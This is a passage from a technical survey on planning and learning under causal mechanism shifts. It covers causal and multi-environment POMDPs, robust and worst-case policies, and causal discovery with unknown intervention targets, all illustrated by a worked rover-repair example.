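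The theorem also covers infinite shift sets, such as all false-alarm rates between 0 and 1. The sum over shifts then becomes an integral, and the proof follows an approach that Porta, Spaan and Vlassis used for robots with continuous states. There are still finitely many α-functions, but each one now depends on a continuous variable, so a finite list of values cannot always represent it. If the shifted sensor has an unknown false-alarm rate f, the plan with one test is worth 10f − 1 under the sensor shift, and the plan with up to two tests is worth −10f² + 21f − 2. At f = 0.6, these formulas give 5 and 7 again.

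BEETLE, an earlier planning algorithm for environments with unknown transition probabilities, also uses polynomials of this kind. It represents its α-functions as polynomials in those probabilities (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, 2015).

### Bayes-adaptive models

Treating unknown parts of a model as hidden state long predates causal POMDPs. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace the idea to work on dual control in the early 1960s, in which a controller has to steer a system while learning its parameters.

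The modern version for discrete problems is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a POMDP in which the agent can see the state. In the Bayes-adaptive version, the agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it counts each transition, starting from counts that represent its prior. Its enlarged state, or hyper-state, consists of the ordinary state and all the counts. If the rover could see its slips and started with counts of one slip and four steps without a slip, it would estimate the slip probability at 1/5. After one more slip, the counts would be two and four, and the estimate would be 1/3.

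*A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) extends this to hidden states with the Bayes-adaptive POMDP, in which the agent doesn't always know which count to increase. If the rover's sensor is unchanged and gives a positive reading while the rover is driving, the counts become two and four with probability 0.69 and one and five with probability 0.31. The agent needs a joint belief over the state and the counts, because they are coupled in the same way as the rover's slips and shifts.

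Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call an optimal policy for such a model Bayes-optimal. The rover's policy of testing between 5/13 and 5/7 is a small example.

A basic Bayes-adaptive model differs from a causal POMDP mainly in its hypotheses, because it allows any transition probabilities and learns them gradually, while a shift set contains particular alternatives. Suppose the rover takes eight readings while parked and five are positive. A Bayes-adaptive rover that started with counts of one false alarm and nine correct negatives would estimate the false-alarm rate at 6/18, or 0.33. A rover with the three-member shift set and the original prior would give the sensor shift a probability of about 0.99 and estimate the rate at 0.59.

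The shift set is better if the true rate is 0.6. If the true rate is 0.35, the first rover's estimate will approach it as readings accumulate, but the second rover will never give it any probability. Ross and colleagues note that, for finite sets and smooth families of parameters, the posterior converges to the true value as long as the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of it. This favours spreading the prior widely, although doing so slows learning.

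### Hidden-parameter models

Hidden-parameter models fall between these two approaches. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) considers families of tasks that differ in a few unknown quantities. For example, an agent that has swung several bats picks up a new one whose length it does not know. The length θ comes from a prior, stays fixed during the task, and determines the transition function T(s′ | s, a, θ).

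Doshi-Velez and Konidaris describe this as a type of POMDP in which the parameters are the hidden state. Unlike a general POMDP, it assumes that the agent would face an ordinary MDP if it knew θ, and that θ does not change during the task. A causal POMDP with an unknown shift keeps only the second assumption, because the rover could not see its slips even if it knew the domain.

In the 2013 model, the agent uses data from several earlier tasks to learn how the parameters affect the dynamics. The predicted change in each part of the state is a sum of terms, one for each relevant parameter. A yes-or-no variable indicates whether a parameter is relevant to that part of the state under a given action. The prior favours explanations in which a few parameters account for most of the predictions. This resembles the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, but a learned parameter need not correspond to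 one causal mechanism, because it can affect several parts of the state.

One experiment used a cart that balances a pole, with the pole's mass and length as the hidden quantities. The model learned from seven combinations of mass and length, then adapted to new ones using 50 observations. Its mean squared error in predicting the pole's angular acceleration was about a sixth that of a model that pooled all the data without distinguishing between poles. The experiment tested only prediction because the same policy is optimal for all the poles.

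Killian (2017), in *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, notes that the original model didn't allow nonlinear interactions between the parameters and the state, and required training data from all states. The new version removes both limits by giving the learned dynamics model the state, action and hidden parameters together as input.

*Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs Transferable Model-based RL in a Handful of Trials* (2020) contains the closest match to a shift set with one entry per mechanism. One of its models uses a single hidden variable for everything that differs between tasks. Another uses a separate hidden variable for each aspect known to vary, and the designer specifies this structure in advance.

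Recent papers still use these formalisms. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) describes hidden-parameter MDPs as the special case of contextual MDPs in which the context is hidden and fixed for the episode. The rover's domain is such a context. In *Learning What Matters* (2026), a robot's policy has to both earn reward and collect data for estimating the hidden parameters. Planning with a joint belief needs no separate objective for collecting data, because a test is already valued by how much it improves later decisions. *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) allows the parameters to drift from step to step. To allow this in a causal POMDP, the shift would need its own transition probabilities.

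### What the causal structure adds

A planner that receives a list of transition functions and their probabilities computes the same plan whether or not the list came from a causal graph. The causal structure matters earlier, when a designer decides which functions to put on the list and what probability to assign each one.

Each hypothesis can change one mechanism and keep the rest. Ten mechanisms with three alternative versions each then give 31 hypotheses, including "no shift", compared with more than a million if any number of mechanisms may change. The hypotheses don't require data from the changed environment. Given only the new slip probability, the causal model predicts that the wheel shift raises the rate of positive readings to 0.66 while driving and doesn't affect readings while parked. A hidden-parameter model that learns from data would need examples of tasks with different slip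 rates to make this kind of prediction.

The designer can also combine hypotheses about different mechanisms. If both the wheels and the sensor have shifted, the probability of a positive reading while driving is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81, and while parked it is 0.6. The designer can calculate both probabilities from the numbers already specified for the two single shifts. In the reversed model, where each shift changes all three numbers, the designer cannot directly derive the numbers for the combined shift from those for each shift alone.

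Sharing a mechanism across states also lets an agent use evidence from one state to predict what will happen in others. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that Bayes-adaptive models commonly treat the unknown probabilities for different states and actions as independent. If the rover works on ten similar slopes and keeps separate counts for each, it learns nothing about the other nine from slips on one. Under a wheel shift, the slip probability rises on all ten, so slips on the first slope are a reason to avoid the others. Designers of Bayes-adaptive models can get a similar effect by manually grouping states so that they share parameters.

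In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs*, Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018) tested how much a factored structure helps. Their agent keeps a joint belief over the state, the graph and the counts for each variable's conditional distribution. One test has the same form as the rover's repair problem. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent's reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for finding the gold and −1 for each time it listens for the tiger. Listening identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time, but the agent initially believes the figure is 60%.

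Katt and colleagues added seven irrelevant yes-or-no features, which raised the number of states from 2 to 256. An agent with separate counts for every state had not learned a usable model after 400 episodes. The factored agent did worse at first, because half of its initial candidate graphs had no arrow from the tiger's position to the sound, but it learned to do better. In a navigation task with cells that trap the agent, the factored agent converged in fewer than 200 episodes, while the agent with separate counts had not converged after 500.

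These results support using a compact graph, whether or not it is causal. The experiments did not test whether limiting the number of changed mechanisms helps, but they do show that a wrong graph can hurt performance. A simpler version of the factored agent, which never added new candidate graphs to its belief, sometimes settled on a graph in which the sound did not depend on the tiger. It then opened doors at random and averaged −45.

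The causal structure also helps designers set the prior, because they often know about individual parts. Ross and colleagues mention that manufacturers specify the accuracy of many sensors and actuators. Maintenance records could also show how often tyres wear out. If the mechanisms shift independently, the designer can multiply their probabilities to get the probability of any combination of shifts. With ten mechanisms that each have a 5% chance of having changed, the probability is about 0.60 that none has changed, 0.32 that exactly one has, 0.07 that two have and 0.01 that more have. This prior favours shifts in few mechanisms but still allows for shifts in many.

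If the rover's two shifts each had an independent 0.1 chance of occurring, the prior probability of both would be 0.01, and the two positive readings would raise that probability to 0.07. If a single cause, such as a move to a harsher region, could produce both shifts, the designer would have to set a higher prior for the double shift, but could not tell how much higher from separate records for each part.

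## What if the agent has no good prior over the possible shifts?

Planning with a joint belief requires a starting probability for every shift. For an agent without prior knowledge, Ceriscioli and Mohan suggest a uniform prior over states and shifts. But a uniform prior depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. In the repair example, where either the wheel shift or the sensor shift has occurred, it gives the wheel shift a probability of 0.5, so the rover should test before it chooses a repair. If the designer instead lists worn tyres, wet ground and loose gravel as three shifts with the same slip probability, their combined probability is 0.75, and the rover fits chains without a test, although nobody has learned anything new about the environment.

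The alternative is to do without a prior and look for the policy that does best in the worst domain of the shift set.

### The worst case in the repair example

An immediate repair earns 10 if it is the right one and 0 if not. Testing first is worth 8 under the wheel shift and 5 under the sensor shift, so it guarantees 5, the most that any single plan can guarantee. The rover can do better by choosing a plan at random. Suppose it tests first with probability y and otherwise recalibrates at once. Its expected reward is then

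- under the wheel shift: 8y
- under the sensor shift: 5y + 10(1 − y) = 10 − 5y

Both equal 80/13, or about 6.15, at y = 10/13. A higher y gives less under the sensor shift, and a lower y gives less under the wheel shift.

No policy can guarantee more than 80/13. If the wheel shift has probability 5/13, testing first and recalibrating both average 80/13, and fitting chains averages 50/13. A policy that earned more than 80/13 under both shifts would average more than 80/13 at this probability, which is impossible.

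The PWLC value function is lowest at the belief 5/13. The value is 10 − 10p to the left of that point, which falls as p rises, and 5 + 3p to the right, which rises. But a rover that adopted 5/13 as its prior would not get the guarantee, because it would have no reason to prefer testing to recalibrating, and if it always recalibrated, it would earn nothing under a wheel shift. The guarantee comes from testing with probability 10/13 and recalibrating with probability 3/13.

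The guarantee is also an average over the rover's own random choice. In 3 out of 13 cases, the rover recalibrates at once, which earns nothing if the wheels have shifted. Randomizing helps only because the shift does not depend on the outcome of the random choice. An opponent who could see that outcome before setting the shift could limit the rover to 5.

### Multi-environment POMDPs

Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study this problem in general. A multi-environment POMDP is a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations. The transitions, observation probabilities, rewards and starting distribution may all differ between environments. The aim is to find a policy π that achieves

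max_π min_i V_i(π)

where V_i(π) is the value of π in environment i. Their example is a conservation project in which experts disagree about how well controlling feral cats protects an endangered bird. The rewards need a common scale, because otherwise the worst environment may just be the one whose expert used different units.

A causal POMDP with a finite set of shifts is a multi-environment POMDP with one environment per shift. As with a joint belief, we can add the environment's label to the state, but the enlarged POMDP has a set of possible starting beliefs instead of a single one. An imaginary opponent, usually called nature, picks the worst of them. Bovy and colleagues call this an adversarial-belief POMDP and prove that it has the same value as the original problem. Letting nature spread its belief over several environments doesn't lower the value, because a policy's average value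 over environments is never below its value in the worst one.

Once a solver has found the α-vectors, two linear programs give the answer. One finds nature's belief b by minimizing v, subject to

Σ_i α(i) b(i) ≤ v for every α-vector

The other finds the agent's mix by giving each α-vector a probability y(α) and maximizing v, subject to

Σ_α y(α) α(i) ≥ v for every environment i

Both programs have the same optimal v. For the rover, the first gives a probability of 5/13 for the wheel shift, and the second gives the mix of testing and recalibrating. The PWLC theorem is useful even to an agent without a prior, because the worst-case value is the minimum of the same value function.

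*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that a mix of at most n deterministic policies is enough for n environments. An ordinary POMDP needs only one deterministic policy.

### How well does AB-HSVI work?

Listing every α-vector soon becomes impractical, so Bovy and colleagues adapt an approximate method called heuristic search value iteration (HSVI). HSVI keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value function. It tightens these bounds by exploring sequences of actions and observations from one starting belief, but it guarantees accuracy only at that belief. Their version, AB-HSVI, uses the lower bound to compute the worst starting belief nature could choose, runs one search from there, and repeats both steps until the bounds at the current worst belief are close enough.

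They tested it on RockSample, where an agent moves around a grid and earns 10 for sampling a good rock and −10 for a bad one. It can check a rock from a distance, and the reliability of the check depends on the distance. The agent knows how many rocks are good but has no probabilities for which ones, so each combination is an environment. These are the results for a 3 × 3 grid:

| Good rocks | Value if the agent knows the environment | Value if it assumes a wrong one | Worst-case value of robust policy | Computing time |
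|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 16.31 to 17.65 | −1.35 to −0.84 | 15.55 | 2.1 times |
| 1 of 3 | 15.88 to 17.60 | −0.88 to −0.41 | 14.17 | 17.7 times |
| 1 of 4 | 17.17 to 18.07 | −1.35 to −0.45 | 14.37 | 65.1 times |
| 2 of 3 | 23.75 to 26.22 | 5.70 to 9.07 | 22.56 | 5.5 times |

The last column compares AB-HSVI with solving each environment separately. With one good rock out of five, AB-HSVI did not converge within the one-hour limit, and its bounds were still 5.16 apart.

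The robust policy performs almost as well as one that knows the environment. Comparing it with a policy based on a wrong assumption is less informative, because an agent that is certain which rocks are good has no reason to check them. Bovy and colleagues did not include an agent with a uniform prior, which would have a reason to check.

They also tested AB-HSVI on seven sizes of a randomly generated version of the bird problem. It converged within an hour on five sizes when the environments differed only in their observation probabilities, on two when they differed only in their transitions, and on one when they differed in both. This suggests planning for an unknown sensor fault may be easier than planning for an unknown change in the dynamics.

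Brice and colleagues have since published a faster exact algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps. On a three-step RockSample problem with one good rock out of three, it took 0.06 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for the earlier tool.

### Policy gradients for large sets of environments

A shift set can easily be too large for AB-HSVI. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) addresses sets with thousands of environments. A hidden-model POMDP is essentially a multi-environment POMDP, in which nature picks the environment at the start and cannot change it later.

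Their algorithm, RFPG, searches for a good policy with a limited number of memory states. In each round, a verification tool finds the environment where the current policy does worst. The tool merges the transitions that environments share, so it doesn't have to check each environment separately. RFPG then takes ten small steps to improve the policy in that worst environment. These steps can make the policy worse in other environments, so the worst-case value doesn't rise steadily, and RFPG may miss the best policy. When time runs out, it returns the best policy it has found.

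The experiments used six families of problems, each with between 81 and about 131,000 environments. Galesloot and colleagues first drew ten environments at random from each family and compared RFPG with several other methods on those ten. Some of these planned with a uniform prior over the ten environments, a comparison missing from the RockSample tests. In three families, the best uniform-prior policy had a worst-case score between 95% and 105% of RFPG's. In the other three, it reached only 85%, 68% and 61%. Depending on the problem, averaging over environments can be nearly as good as planning for the worst one, or much worse.

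They then evaluated the policies on the full families. In the largest family, the best competing policy, trained on ten environments, reached 64% of the score of RFPG trained on the whole family. RFPG trained on the same ten environments reached 91%, so seeing more environments explains only part of the gap. But in a family of 1,600 environments, RFPG did 23% better when trained on ten environments than when trained on all of them, with the same one-hour limit.

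### What if nature can choose again at every step?

Earlier work on robust planning gave nature more freedom. Osogami (2015), in *Robust partially observable Markov decision process*, assumes that the transition and observation probabilities lie in a known convex set, one that contains every mixture of its members. Nature picks the worst probabilities from this set at every step, separately for each state and action. In one of his test problems, an agent must decide whether to detour to read a sign whose error rate is uncertain.

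Osogami proves that the value function is still convex, even though the minimum of several convex functions is often not convex. The proof uses a minimax theorem to swap the agent's maximum and nature's minimum, which is valid when the sets are convex. Ceriscioli and Mohan cite his paper as a case where structured uncertainty preserves the PWLC form, but Osogami notes that the function is not necessarily piecewise linear. His algorithm approximates it from below with finitely many α-vectors.

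Rectangularity is the assumption that nature can choose probabilities separately for each state, or for each pair of state and action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains why methods based on value functions need it. A value function gives each state a number. If the same choice of probabilities had to apply to two states, the choice that minimized the value of one might raise the value of the other, leaving no single worst-case value function.

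In fully observed models with rectangular uncertainty, it makes no difference whether nature chooses once or at every step, as Suilen notes in a seminar on robust planning. The repair example isn't rectangular, because one shift determines both how the sensor behaves and which repair will work. Giving nature more freedom there lowers the guarantee:

| What nature can choose | Best plan | Guaranteed reward |
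|---|---|---|
| One shift for the whole task | Test first with probability 10/13, otherwise recalibrate | 6.15 |
| A new shift at each step | Toss a coin between the two repairs | 5 |
| A new shift for each step and action | Either repair, without a test | 0 |

In the second row, the shift can differ between the test and the repair, so the test reading is useless. In the third row, nature can make chains fail as if the sensor had shifted and recalibration fail as if the wheels had shifted, even though no single shift causes both failures.

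The assumption generally fits causal shifts poorly, because a change in one mechanism alters many entries of the transition table together, and a rectangular set leaves out that connection. With such a set, the rover's ten slopes would count as separate risks even under a wheel shift. Choosing again at each step makes more sense for intermittent faults, such as a loose mounting that sometimes rattles.

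### Ambiguous POMDPs

Saghafian (2018), in *Ambiguous partially observable Markov decision processes*, considers it too conservative to plan only for the worst case. His agent has a set of possible models but no probabilities over them, and a pessimism level λ between 0 and 1. At each step, it values the future at λ times its value under the worst model plus (1 − λ) times its value under the best one. If we apply this rule once to the three repair plans, testing first scores 5λ + 8(1 − λ) and either immediate repair scores 10(1 − λ), so the rover should test first if λ is above 2/7.

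The value function of an ambiguous POMDP may not be piecewise linear and convex (PWLC). Suppose p is the probability of some hidden state, and the future is worth 10p under one model and 10 − 10p under another. A fully pessimistic agent uses the smaller of the two values, which rises to 5 at p = 0.5 and then falls. This function is not convex, so it cannot be the maximum of a set of linear functions. Saghafian gives a full example with three models of how inflation affects unemployment, where the value function is not convex at a pessimism level of 0.95.

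He also proves that the PWLC form survives if the worst model for each action and period is the same at every belief. This happens, for example, when one model's observations are a scrambled version of every other model's. If the rover's only candidates are "no shift" and the sensor shift, the sensor shift is always the worst model, because a fixed matrix turns the working sensor's readings into the faulty sensor's.

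Saghafian notes that a prior over the models would turn the problem back into an ordinary POMDP. Such a prior keeps the value function of a causal POMDP piecewise linear and convex (PWLC) when the shift is unknown.

### Choosing between a prior and the worst case

*Multi-model Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses a prior. Its agent learns a distribution over the candidate models from its observations and maximizes the expected reward. Brice and colleagues object that optimizing the average under an arbitrary prior can conceal poor performance in one of the models. For example, a rover that gives the wheel shift a probability of 0.1 recalibrates at once and expects to earn 9, but it earns 0 under the wheel shift. If wheel shifts actually make up half of all cases, it earns only 5 on average. The worst-case mix earns 6.15 under either shift, but if the prior of 0.1 was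 right, that is 2.85 less per task than the rover would average by recalibrating at once.

Planning for the worst case has the opposite problem, because a very implausible shift can determine the plan. Suppose the designer adds a broken axle, which makes both repairs worthless, to the set of possible shifts. No plan can now guarantee more than 0, and testing first would earn −1 if the axle were broken. The worst-case criterion therefore rules out testing and gives the rover no reason to prefer one repair to the other, even if axles almost never break.

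Minimizing the largest regret avoids this failure. With a broken axle, the rover loses at most 1 compared with the best plan, so that case hardly matters. The best policy is again to test with probability 10/13 and otherwise recalibrate, with an expected regret of at most 3.85. But this criterion still doesn't account for how likely each shift is.

A worst-case agent also has to stick to its plan. After a positive test reading, the plan is to recalibrate. If the rover instead solved the worst-case problem again, with both shifts still possible, it would toss a coin, because that guarantees 5 while recalibrating guarantees 0. The test would then have been wasted. A rover with a prior doesn't have this problem, because its updated belief takes the reading into account.

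A designer with a rough idea of the probabilities can use a range of priors, since an adversarial-belief POMDP allows any set of starting beliefs. If maintenance records put the share of wheel shifts between 10% and 30%, the rover's lowest value is 7, which occurs at 30%, and it should recalibrate at once. If the records only narrow the share to between 20% and 60%, the range includes the worst-case share of 5/13, and the rover can guarantee no more than it could without any records.

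## Can the agent find out which mechanism has changed?

An agent may know that something has changed without knowing which mechanism, or know which mechanism without knowing its new probabilities. Suppose the rover's slip sensor starts reading positive on 66% of driving steps instead of 26%. A few dozen steps are enough to detect a shift, but the wheel shift and the sensor shift explain the readings equally well. If 60% of readings taken while the rover is parked are also positive, the sensor's mechanism must have changed, because a parked rover never slips.

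The rover still doesn't know exactly how the sensor changed, since the detection rate may have changed along with the false-alarm rate. If s is the slip probability and d the new detection rate, the driving readings show only that

s·d + (1 − s)·0.6 = 0.66

If the wheels are as before, s is 0.2 and d must be 0.9. But if the wheels may have changed too, s = 0.6 and d = 0.7 fit the readings equally well. The steep route is better in the first case and the flat route in the second. The rover can't tell the two cases apart however many readings it takes, so its choice of route depends on whether it assumes that only one mechanism changed.

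### A coin with two explanations

Ceriscioli and Mohan note that even someone who knows a variable's distribution before and after a shift can't always tell which shift occurred. Their example is a fair coin that comes up heads with probability 3/4 after the shift. At least two matrices explain the change:

| Matrix | Heads stays heads | Tails becomes heads | New chance of heads if it was 0.5 | New chance of heads if it was 0.9 |
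|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The matrices make the same prediction for a fair coin but not for a coin that originally had a 0.9 chance of heads. A matrix for two values has two free numbers, and each original distribution gives one equation. A matrix for m values has m(m − 1) free numbers, and each distribution gives m − 1 equations, so determining the matrix requires m original distributions, none of them a weighted sum of the others.

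The agent can therefore tell A from B only if the coin's original distribution varies. If the agent controls one of the coin's causes, it can vary the distribution. Otherwise it has to wait for something else to vary it. If the distribution never varies, both matrices give the same transition function, so the ratio of the probabilities the agent assigns to them stays the same, and its plans don't depend on which matrix is correct.

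The rover can vary the distribution of its readings by driving or parking. Let a be the probability that a positive reading stays positive, and b the probability that a negative one becomes positive. After the sensor shift, the rover finds that

0.26a + 0.74b = 0.66 while driving
0.10a + 0.90b = 0.60 while parked

The only solution is a = 0.9375 and b = 0.5625, which gives the matrix for the sensor shift. The rover can work this out without seeing a slip, as long as the slip probability hasn't changed and the same matrix applies to both actions.

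### Comparing domains when the graph is unknown

Research on causal discovery (learning causal graphs from data) deals with a harder problem, in which both the graph and the intervention's targets, the variables whose mechanisms it changes, are unknown. Data from a single domain generally narrow the graph only to a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same conditional independencies. Data from several domains can narrow it further, because mechanisms that stay the same leave some conditional distributions unchanged.

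Jaber, Kocaoglu and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions with Unknown Targets*, treat a graph and a list of targets as one joint hypothesis. Two hypotheses are equivalent if they allow the same collections of distributions. To check this, Jaber and colleagues add a node F for each pair of domains, with arrows to every variable whose mechanism differs between the two, much like the S nodes in a selection diagram. If there are no hidden common causes, two hypotheses are equivalent exactly when their enlarged graphs have

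- the same connections, ignoring the direction of the arrows;
- the same unshielded colliders, which are variables where arrows meet from two variables that are not connected to each other.

Unlimited data determine which mechanisms differ between two domains, even if the direction of some arrows remains unknown, because equivalent hypotheses must connect F to the same variables. But the data don't determine which domain was altered. If the mechanisms of X and Y both differ, one domain may have both changes, or each may have one. *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (2020) removes this ambiguity in its theorem on unknown targets by assuming that one dataset has no interventions. An agent with a model of the original domain can similarly treat that domain as the unaltered one.

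These results also depend on faithfulness, the assumption that every independence and every unchanged distribution in the data follows from the graph and the targets, not from a numerical coincidence. In the rover example, suppose engineers record both slips and readings while driving, in one domain with the wheel shift and another with the sensor shift. Both mechanisms differ between these domains, but the rate of positive readings happens to be 0.66 in each.

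The algorithm that Jaber and colleagues propose would treat the equal rates of positive readings as proof that the sensor's mechanism is the same in both domains, and would remove the connection between F and the reading. It would keep the connection between F and the slip, because the slip rates differ. It would then make the slip a collider, because the rates of positive readings match without conditioning on slips. The version for graphs without hidden common causes would output a graph in which readings cause slips. Exact coincidences are rare, but a near match can have the same effect when data are limited.

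### Hidden common causes

A hidden common cause can make an unchanged mechanism look as if it has changed. Suppose half of the rover's driving steps happen in cold weather, but nobody records the weather. The sensor detects every slip in cold weather but only 60% of slips in warm weather. The wheels slip with probability 0.3 in cold weather and 0.1 in warm weather, so the overall slip probability is 0.2, and the sensor detects 90% of slips. Worn tyres then raise the slip probability to 0.8 in cold weather and 0.6 in warm weather. The overall slip probability is now 0.7, but only 57% of slips happen in cold weather, compared with 75% before. The detection rate therefore falls to 83%, although the sensor has not changed.

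Jaber and colleagues give the general form of this problem for two variables. In one hypothesis, X causes Y, the two share a hidden cause, and the intervention changes only X's mechanism. In an equivalent hypothesis, Y causes X, there is no hidden cause, and the intervention changes both mechanisms. An agent that counts changed mechanisms could therefore get both the number and the causal direction wrong.

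*Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) uses this effect to look for hidden causes. The method distinguishes intrinsic shifts, which are changes in the true mechanisms, from apparent shifts caused by missing variables or data selection. It assumes that intrinsic shifts are independent across variables, and that each mechanism has a probability below 0.5 of differing between two randomly chosen domains. If two variables repeatedly seem to shift together, a hidden cause is a likely explanation. An agent that has seen only one new domain can't check for repeated joint shifts.

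Another approach is to assume that hidden causes act the same way in every domain. The survey *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes BACKSHIFT, a method for linear systems that compares covariance matrices across domains. The hidden causes contribute the same amount to each matrix, so their contribution cancels out when the matrices are compared. The remaining differences can identify the causal coefficients if the shifts vary enough.

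### Bayesian methods for unknown targets

Eaton and Murphy (2007), in *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions*, add a node for each intervention and learn which variables it affects, together with the rest of the graph. Their algorithm calculates the exact probability of each arrow by summing over all orderings of the variables, which is practical for up to about 20 variables.

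The calculation can separate targets from other variables because it assumes that interventions are local. In a longer manuscript, *Belief net structure learning from uncertain interventions*, they explain that data from two domains can be combined for every mechanism that is the same in both. Suppose the sensor detected 90 out of 100 slips before a shift and 90 out of 100 after it. With a uniform prior over each unknown detection rate, the data are more probable under a single shared rate than under two separate rates by a factor of

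101² · C(100, 10)² / (201 · C(200, 20)) ≈ 9.4

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the sensor detected only 70 out of 100 slips after the shift, the data would instead be about 79 times as probable under separate rates. The comparison therefore favours an unchanged mechanism when the data agree, even without a prior that favours sparse shifts.

Eaton and Murphy applied their method to measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells. The data covered nine conditions with 600 cells each. In six of the conditions, experimenters had added a chemical meant to act on a particular protein. The method found the known target of every chemical but one, without being given these targets as input.

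The method also assigned several targets to each chemical, usually a protein and some of its immediate neighbours in the network. For example, a chemical that inhibits the protein pip2 also seemed to act directly on its neighbour plcy. Eaton and Murphy consider this biologically plausible, because some of the chemicals work by altering hidden variables that affect several proteins. Without a complete list of true effects, the experiment shows that the method can recover intended targets, but not how many of the additional targets are real.

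*BaCaDI* (Hägele, Rothfuss and colleagues, 2022) replaces the exact sum with an approximation that can handle larger graphs and continuous variables. It keeps a joint belief over the graph, its mechanisms, and the targets and effects of each intervention. It assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that each intervention changes few mechanisms.

The main experiments used random graphs with 20 variables, with one hard intervention on each variable in turn. BaCaDI received 100 samples from the original domain and only 10 from each of the 20 altered ones. Over 30 random tasks in each setting, it recovered the causal structure better than three earlier methods. It was largely on par with the best of them at finding the intervention targets. That method, UT-IGSP, tests for independencies and unchanged distributions. UT-IGSP took less than two minutes on average, while BaCaDI took about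 an hour on linear models and more than eight hours on nonlinear ones.

The interventions in these tests were easy to detect because each set a variable's mean at least 5 units from zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect slight changes from limited data. They also note that the exact posterior is intractable for graphs with more than five variables, which makes it hard to check the approximation. A small undetected shift may not matter much to an agent at a single step, but its effects can add up over a long plan.

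An agent can compute a posterior over intervention targets even when more data would not reveal the true ones. *Bayesian causal discovery from unknown general interventions* (2023) notes that the first Bayesian work on uncertain targets left identifiability open. Kuipers and Moffa have since developed a Bayesian score for soft interventions whose targets and effects may both be unknown (*The interventional Bayesian Gaussian equivalent score for Bayesian causal inference*, 2025).

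### How many domains are enough?

Recent results differ greatly depending on their assumptions. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) proves that two additional domains are enough to identify a graph of any size, provided the domains differ sufficiently, the noise is Gaussian and the model is invertible. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) extends this to all acyclic models whose noise terms can be recovered from the variables. In both papers, the functions that connect causes to effects stay the same across domains. The results would therefore cover a change in how often grip is poor, but not a change in how the wheels respond to grip.

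*Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) allows for hidden variables and selected data. It proves that a separate intervention on every observed variable is sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, to determine its target graph. An environment that changes by itself is unlikely to provide all of these interventions.

Data from fewer domains can be enough when few mechanisms change. *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments* (2025) studies the effect of a treatment on an outcome in a linear model with two domains. If exactly one parameter differs between the domains, the data determine the effect, even if it isn't known in advance which parameter changed. The data no longer determine the effect if two of the noise distributions change at once. The rover's equation for s and d has the same problem,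 because a second changed mechanism adds an unknown but no new equation.

*Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (Xu, Taeb and colleagues, 2026) searches for the combination of graph and targets with the best score, which measures fit to the data with a penalty for every arrow and every target. Its new formulation reached a proven best score in 126 of 180 tests, compared with 34 for a direct formulation. The method covers linear models with Gaussian noise, hard interventions and no hidden common causes. The graph with the best score can still be wrong if there is little data or these assumptions fail. *SCOUT* (2026) handles soft interventions with unknown targets in graphs with feedback loops, which most of the other methods exclude.

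The rover already has a causal graph, the original probabilities and a short list of candidate shifts, so it has much less to learn than a causal discovery method does. But those methods usually work with records of the variables whose mechanisms may have changed, and the rover never observes its slips. It can distinguish two shifts only if some policy makes at least one sequence of observations more probable under one shift than under the other.

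### Does the belief converge on the true shift?

Ceriscioli and Mohan say their framework supports the "detection and identification" of changes, but they do not prove that the belief converges on the true shift. Convergence cannot be guaranteed for every policy. For example, if the rover only drives, the relative odds of the wheel shift and the sensor shift never change.

A weaker guarantee does hold whenever the shift set includes the true shift σ* and the prior gives it a positive probability. Let r be the odds of a false shift σ against σ*. An observation o multiplies r by P(o | σ) / P(o | σ*), where both probabilities take account of the agent's past actions and observations. Averaged over the observations that σ* can produce, the new odds are

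Σ_o P(o | σ*) · r · P(o | σ) / P(o | σ*) ≤ r

The odds of a false shift therefore never rise on average. By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, they have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times their starting value. This limits how badly the evidence can mislead the agent, but the odds may also never fall.

For the odds to keep falling, the agent has to keep taking actions for which the two shifts predict different observations. Each positive reading while parked multiplies the odds of a sensor shift against a wheel shift by 6, and each negative one multiplies them by 4/9. If the sensor has shifted, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

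0.6 · ln 6 + 0.4 · ln(4/9) ≈ 0.75

per reading. Starting from even odds, it takes about seven parked readings on average to become 99% sure of one shift or the other. If the wheels have shifted, it takes about nine.

### When it is better not to find out

An agent that maximizes reward has no reason to identify the shift for its own sake. In the repair task, the right repair earns 10 and each parked reading subtracts 1. If the two shifts are equally likely, a rover that takes readings until it is 99% sure needs about eight on average and earns about 2, while one that chooses a repair at random earns 5 on average.

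The best plan with at most two tests earns 6.6, but it leads to the wrong repair 19% of the time under the wheel shift and 16% of the time under the sensor shift. The rover can plan well and still make these errors, because avoiding them would lower its total reward.

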